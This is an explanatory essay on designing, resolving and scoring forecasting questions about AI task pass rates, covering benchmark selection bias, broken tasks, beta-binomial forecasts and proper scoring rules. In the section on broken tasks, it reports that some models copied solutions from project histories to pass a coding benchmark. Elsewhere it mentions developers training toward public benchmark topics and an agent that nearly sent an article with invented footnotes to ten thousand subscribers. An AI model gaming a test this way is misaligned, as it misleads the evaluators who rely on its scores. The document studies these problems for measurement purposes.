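For research at AI companies, Epoch AI has started to build a better frame than O\*NET, with a much more specific list of over sixty tasks. One category, running experiments and systems, includes monitoring training runs and catching problems as they arise. Epoch's researchers rated how much current AI automates each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement).

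Such a list would show which parts of the job a benchmark covers. If a score rises on tasks that involve writing code for experiments, a forecaster could see from the list that nobody has tested decisions about which experiments to run. He could also use the list for two-stage sampling, with the sixty tasks as categories. If he drew one real example of each task and the average within-category variance were 0.20, as in the firm example, the pass rate would have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

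He would still have to find real examples and decide how much weight each task deserves. Epoch suggests classifying the records of how AI companies use AI internally. This would show how common each task is among the work people already use AI for, but it would miss tasks nobody uses AI for yet. The ratings can't replace a pass rate either. Level 4 means that AI completes most of a task while a person supervises and corrects it, so the rating doesn't measure how often the AI would succeed alone.

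### Tasks chosen because AI fails them

Benchmark makers often want tasks that current systems can't do. According to Kwa and colleagues, the makers of HellaSwag (a sentence-completion test) and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard questions) filtered their problems against the best language models of the time. Harbor-Index, a recent benchmark, contains only tasks that three leading models mostly failed.

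The client datasets illustrate the effect. Half are tidy and half are untidy, and the AI system's pass rate is 90% on the tidy ones and 30% on the untidy ones. If a tester lets the system try each dataset once and keeps only those it fails, about an eighth of the kept datasets will be tidy ones that it failed by chance. The last column shows a better system, which passes 96% of the tidy datasets and 54% of the untidy ones.

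| Datasets | First attempt | Second attempt, same system | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the system failed | 0% | 37.5% | 59% |
| All datasets | 60% | 60% | 75% |

On the selected datasets, the pass rate seems to rise from 0% to 59%, but 37.5 points of that rise would appear without any improvement. A tester can avoid this part of the error by retesting the old system after choosing the tasks. The remaining rise, from 37.5% to 59%, is real, but it is larger than the 15-point rise in the population. A forecaster who extends it to all datasets will expect too much progress, even though the selected tasks make the current system look worse than it is.

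The simplest remedy is to choose the tasks before seeing any AI results. METR did this for its shortest tasks. It wrote 71 of them without running any model, then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

Collections also change when AI gets too good at them. The version that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks. The number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, or from 8% of the collection to 14%, so the same system would probably have a lower overall pass rate. METR's time horizon is less affected because it compares success at each task length. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated, so METR will need even longer tasks.

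### Training towards the tasks

A developer can also raise a score by training its model on tasks like those in a benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so developers could do this easily and sometimes without meaning to. If a model gets better at these topics but not at other software work, METR's tasks will represent that other work less well, even though the tasks haven't changed.

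METR keeps most of its tasks private. *Think Fast* used the public ones, which come from 11 of HCAST's 78 families. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on equally hard private ones might have seen the public ones in training. But this comparison can't detect training on the same topics, because that would improve the model's results on the private tasks too. Testers need tasks from outside the collection to detect that kind of training.

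The issues from METR's own project are a small test of this kind, since the models could not have seen them. The models did roughly as well on them as the rest of METR's data predicted for tasks that take a contractor the same amount of time. This is some evidence against a large effect, but it comes from a few issues and from models that are now old.

The O\*NET study offers more recent evidence. The success rate of the best models rose by 8 to 10 points a year, and training on the published test can't explain that progress, because GPT-5 wrote the examples and most of the 41 models came out before the examples existed. Developers may well have trained their models on similar office work, but that would make the models more useful to anyone with such work to do.

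### When the work itself changes

People change what they do when AI takes over some of their tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of its podcast, for which staff think of questions in advance. If AI became better at this, their work would shift towards following the answers and asking good questions during the recording. Epoch also expects some AI research tasks to disappear, such as writing memos if AI systems can share results in other ways, and new ones to appear.

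The population pass rate can then fall even if AI stays the same. In the firm where half the tasks are clear-cut (80% pass rate) and half are ill-specified (40%), the overall rate is 60%. Suppose the firm leaves many clear-cut tasks to AI and its staff take on more ill-specified ones, until only a fifth of the staff's tasks are clear-cut. AI would pass 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% of the work that people still do. A forecaster who wants to know how much of today's work AI will be able to do should keep the old mix. A forecaster who wants to know how much of the work people do in the future could be handed to AI also has to forecast the new mix.

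Epoch's examples show how this could happen, but they don't measure how fast the mix of tasks is changing. At the end of 2025, people did about 5.7% of their work tasks with AI's help, according to the figure Todd cites, so AI had probably not changed the mix much across the whole economy. The change could be much faster in AI research, where people use AI far more.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* suggests keeping separate, dated collections of tasks, such as one from the second quarter of 2026 and another from the first quarter of 2027, because the cost of doing a task with AI's help changes over time. Dated collections would also help to measure changes in the work. Suppose a system passes 75% of the 2026 tasks and 65% of the 2027 tasks. If the testers drew both collections at random in the same way, and each is large enough, the 10-point difference comes from the work and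 not from the system.

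## Wording, resolving and scoring the question

Suppose the firm that writes reports from clients' datasets wants to know how much of this work it could leave to AI by the end of 2027. "Will AI be able to write our reports?" has no clear answer if AI can write only some of them. "What share of our reports will AI be able to write?" is better, but people could still disagree about the result if they have different reports, AI systems or standards in mind.

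### A question written out in full

A usable version is "How many of ten randomly drawn client reports will an AI system complete acceptably in December 2027?", with these rules:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | Forecasters answer by 31 January 2027 |
| Population | Every dataset that a client sends from February to July 2027 with a request for a written report, each counting equally |
| Frame | The firm's log of requests, to which staff also add requests made by phone |
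| Draw | In August 2027, a program that takes a public lottery result as its starting number picks ten datasets and five reserves |
| System | One AI system on public sale, which the firm names before anyone tries the ten datasets |
| Budget | One attempt per dataset, with at most four hours, $50 and no human help |
| Grading | Two analysts, who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a report, decide whether they would send it to the client unchanged; a third settles disagreements |
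| Date | The attempts take place from 1 to 14 December 2027 |
| Broken tasks | Before any attempt, an analyst checks all ten datasets and replaces broken ones with reserves, in order |
| Answer | The number of successes, from 0 to 10 |

Ten tasks are enough here because the forecaster's uncertainty is shared across tasks, which limits what additional tasks would add. A question about all the firm's work would need a sample that includes tasks from every category.

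The firm names one system in advance because the best score among several systems is partly luck. If five equally good systems each had a 60% chance of passing each task, and their results were independent, the best score among them on ten tasks would average 77%. A question about the best score of any system is legitimate, but the forecaster must then also guess how many systems people will try.

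The rule about human help also matters, because a system that needs forty comments per report saves the firm much less work than one that needs none. According to Epoch AI, the two rounds of comments that Ho allowed for his article came to about forty.

### What happens to broken tasks

A task is broken if its result doesn't show whether the system did the work. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of problems from real software projects, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* had recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI withdrew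 the recommendation in July.

Broken tasks can make the pass rate too low or too high. Some tests require details that are missing from the instructions, so they reject working solutions. Others check so little that incomplete solutions pass.

In eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and no others would score only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Its result depends heavily on the rule:

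| Rule | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Count every task as graded | 80.3% |
| Count broken tasks as failures | 50.3% to 70% |
| Leave broken tasks out | 72% to 100% |

A forecast of 75% would be about five points too low under the first rule and at least five points too high under the second. Under the third, it could be 25 points too low or slightly too high.

The question also has to specify who decides that a task is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If the true figure were 24%, no system could honestly pass more than 76%, so a score of 80.3% would mean that the model had memorised or copied some solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models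 copied solutions from the projects' histories. The firm should therefore remove its own finished reports on the ten datasets from any files the AI can open.

In the model question, the analyst checks the datasets before anyone tries them, because people look harder for faults in a task when the system has failed it. Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 tasks, and 30% of both the passed and the failed tasks are broken. If reviewers remove all 30 broken tasks, the pass rate stays at 60% (42 of 70). If they examine only the failures and remove the 12 broken ones, the pass rate rises to 68% (60 of 88).

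"Broken" should also have a narrow meaning. Clients often send vague requests, and working out what they want is part of the job. If the analyst replaced every vague request, the sample would contain too many clear-cut tasks. He should replace a dataset only if, for example, the file is unreadable or nobody could tell an acceptable report from an unacceptable one.

### Showing the tasks or only the rule

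In the model question, forecasters know how the firm will draw the datasets but don't see them. A forecaster who did see seven tidy and three untidy datasets should expect 7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 7.2 successes, even if he still thinks the population pass rate is 60%. Seeing the datasets removes his uncertainty about which ones the firm draws. With a spread of 0.09 and his usual shared uncertainty, this lowers the standard deviation of the ten-task pass rate from 0.21 to 0.19.

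That is useful if the firm cares about those ten reports, but if it cares about all its reports, the details can distract forecasters from the population, and the 72% is the answer to a different question. To learn how much the details change people's forecasts, the organisers can ask for a forecast from the rule alone, then show the tasks and ask again.

If forecasters never see the tasks, it doesn't matter to them whether the organisers draw existing datasets before or after the forecast. Drawing early gives the organisers more time to find broken tasks and agree on grading, but tasks can leak, and an organiser could secretly swap an awkward dataset. The organisers can rule out a swap by publishing a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. When the datasets don't exist yet, as in the model question, no developer can have trained on them,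 but forecasters also have to predict what kinds of data clients will send.

Researchers have asked people to forecast a rate from little more than a rule. SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, examined whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when other researchers test them again. In August 2019, before judging any single finding, participants forecast the share that would replicate. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports that 226 people forecast 49% on average. Participants also traded contracts that would pay out in proportion to the actual rate, and the market price implied 47%.

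In April 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reported that 49.3% of 164 papers replicated, which makes the forecast look almost perfect. But some papers contributed several claims, and if each of the 274 claims counts equally, the rate is 55.1%. Across 13 definitions of success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Gordon and colleagues had chosen one definition in advance, a statistically significant effect in the original direction, so nobody could pick the most favourable one afterwards.

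SCORE drew papers at random, but the replications were not a random sample. Which papers researchers tried to replicate depended on resources and on who was available. They started work on only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Psychology's share grew from 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the finished ones. If the 34 unfinished papers had all failed, the replication rate would have been 41%, and if they had all succeeded, 58%. A question about AI tasks needs a rule for counting attempts that nobody finishes or grades.

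Gordon and colleagues note that forecasts for single claims tended to be too optimistic in earlier studies, and they planned to test whether direct forecasts of the rate are more reliable. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of forecasters judged single findings correctly 76% and 78% of the time, by the best measure for each. These figures don't show whether the forecasts were too high on average.

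### From a belief to a forecast of ten results

The forecaster thinks the population pass rate is about 60%, with a standard deviation of 0.15. To forecast the number of successes in ten tasks, he first needs a full distribution for the rate. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, which follow from the mean μ and the variance V:

α + β = μ(1 − μ) / V − 1 = 0.24 / 0.0225 − 1 = 9.67

α is 60% of this, or 5.8, and β is the rest, about 3.9. The two numbers work like a record of 5.8 past successes and 3.9 past failures. The first task has a 5.8/9.67 = 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, he adds one to the successes, and the chance for the second task is 6.8/10.67 = 64%. If it fails, the chance drops to 5.8/10.67 = 54%.

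Continuing in this way gives the beta-binomial distribution, which is the chance of each possible number of successes k in n tasks:

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks succeed, and B is the beta function, which statistical software can calculate. The table compares the result with the forecast of someone sure that the rate is 60%.

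| Successes in ten tasks | Sure the rate is 60% | Unsure, Beta(5.8, 3.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 5% | 13% |
| 4 or 5 | 31% | 27% |
| 6 or 7 | 47% | 34% |
| 8 to 10 | 17% | 26% |

The chance of at least eight successes is therefore 26%. The forecaster who is sure would give a result between four and eight a 90% chance, but the unsure one should give it only 75%.

The distribution also shows how much the forecaster should update on the result. After eight successes and two failures, his belief becomes Beta(13.8, 5.9), so he should expect a population pass rate of 70%, not the 80% observed in the sample.

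If he sees the tasks and gives each its own probability, the mean of his distribution must equal the sum of those probabilities, even if the tasks tend to succeed and fail together. With seven tidy and three untidy datasets, the sum is 7.2, so a distribution with a mean of 6 would be inconsistent with his probabilities. The sum doesn't determine how wide the distribution should be.

### Scoring the forecast

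A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty based on his forecast and the result. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster can't expect a lower penalty by stating anything other than what he believes. The Brier score is a proper rule for yes-or-no questions.

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives one task a 60% chance of being passed, his expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If he forecasts a 60% pass rate for ten tasks, with the same belief about the population, his expected squared error is 0.044. He knows as much in both cases, and his score is lower only because the pass rate is less noisy. Someone who always says 50% would have an expected squared error of 0.054 on the ten-task question, which also looks much better than 0.24.

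Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A forecaster's score should therefore be compared with a baseline forecast on the same question. The current system's pass rate is a natural baseline, since forecasting that rate means expecting no progress. If it is 50%, the forecaster who says 60% improves on the baseline score by 0.01 on either question, from 0.25 to 0.24 for one task and from 0.054 to 0.044 for ten.

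A skill score expresses such an improvement as a share of the baseline's error. Here it is 4% for one task and 18% for ten, although the forecaster's advantage is the same. Skill scores therefore aren't comparable across types of question either. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally not proper, even if the underlying scoring rule is proper. A firm that awards a prize should therefore use the ordinary scores.

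The firm can identify the better forecaster with fewer questions if it asks about pass rates. For the average improvement of 0.01 to be twice its standard deviation, the firm would need about 380 independent single-task questions but only about 70 independent ten-task questions. The 70 questions use 700 tasks, though, so single-task questions require fewer tasks overall if the firm can find hundreds of unrelated ones. Seventy samples from the same category in the same month would not be independent, because all their results depend on the same AI progress.

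Much of the advantage disappears if the organisers turn the pass rate into a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be at least six successes in ten tasks. The forecaster gives that a 60% chance, so his expected squared error is 0.24, the same as for a single task. The organisers should ask for the number of successes, and preferably for the probability of each possible number.

Squared error uses only the mean of a forecast, so it can't reward a well-judged range. The sure and the unsure forecaster both expect 60%, so they always get the same score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole distribution. It is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. With ten tasks, there are ten thresholds: no successes, at most one, and so on up to at most nine. The score for each threshold is the squared difference between the forecast chance that the result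 is at or below it and the outcome, which is 1 if the result was and 0 if it wasn't. The sum of these ten scores is the ranked probability score that *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) defines for ordered outcomes. Dividing it by ten gives the CRPS of the pass rate, and a lower score is better.

| Successes | Squared error, both forecasters | CRPS, sure | CRPS, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.217 | 0.197 |
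| 6 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.051 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.215 | 0.188 |

The sure forecaster scores better only if the result is close to 60%. If the unsure forecaster's belief is right, he will average 0.119 over many such questions and the sure one 0.122. The difference is so small that a few questions won't show which of them judges his own uncertainty better.

A question about one task has only one threshold, so the CRPS equals the Brier score. If a forecaster gives a single figure instead of a distribution, the CRPS equals the distance between that figure and the result. The firm can use the CRPS for all its questions, but it still has to compare each forecaster with a baseline on the same question.

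### What an average hides

A pass rate of 50% can mean that a system always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, or that it succeeds half the time on every task. The difference matters if the firm can let the system retry a task, or needs it to succeed every time.

| Tasks with a 50% pass rate | At least one success in three attempts | Three successes in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
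| Half always succeed, half never | 50% | 50% |
| Each succeeds half the time | 87.5% | 12.5% |

With three attempts at each report, the second system is much more useful than the first if an analyst can spot a bad report at a glance. If nobody checks the reports, the first system is better, provided the firm knows which half it can do.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the results of repeated attempts by fitting a beta-binomial distribution to the number of successes on each problem. The beta distribution describes how success probabilities differ between problems, not how unsure someone is about the overall rate. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses a similar method to predict results over five and ten attempts. Ignoring the differences between problems can cause large errors. With the firm's mix of tidy and untidy datasets, five attempts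 at the same dataset will all succeed 30% of the time. Using the average success rate of 60% for every dataset would give a prediction of only 8%.

An average over the steps of a job can be even more misleading, because one failing step can block the whole job. Ho couldn't use the Substack copy of his article, for example, because it had invented footnotes. Suppose publishing a report takes five steps, and the system succeeds on four of them 95% of the time and on the last 30% of the time. The average is 82%, but if the steps are independent, the system publishes only 24% of reports without help. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about three benchmarks of paid digital work in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* The benchmarks' tasks are relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

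A pass rate also counts a harmless failure the same as a serious one. During Ho's test, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. If some failures are that serious, the firm should ask a separate question about how often they happen.

The firm should ask about a single task when a decision depends on that task, such as whether to leave one important client's report to AI. If it wants to hand over a job that needs every kind of work, it should ask about the lowest pass rate across the categories. The system's average pass rate across the firm's five categories is 60%, but its pass rate for moving finished reports to the website is only 30%.

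A question about the lowest category pass rate needs more tasks per category than one about the average, because the lowest of several observed rates is usually low partly by bad luck. If all five categories had a true pass rate of 60%, the lowest observed rate would average 28% with three tasks in each category and 47% with twenty. If the firm already knows which category is the bottleneck, it can avoid this problem by asking about that category alone.

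The firm needs the full distribution when its costs depend on how far the result is from the average. Suppose it keeps two analysts on standby for the ten reports, and they can rewrite at most four in total. The firm then needs to know the chance that the AI fails on five or more, which is 40% for the unsure forecaster and 37% for the sure one. For seven or more failures, the chances are 13% and 5%, so someone deciding whether to hire a third analyst would care much more about which forecaster is right.
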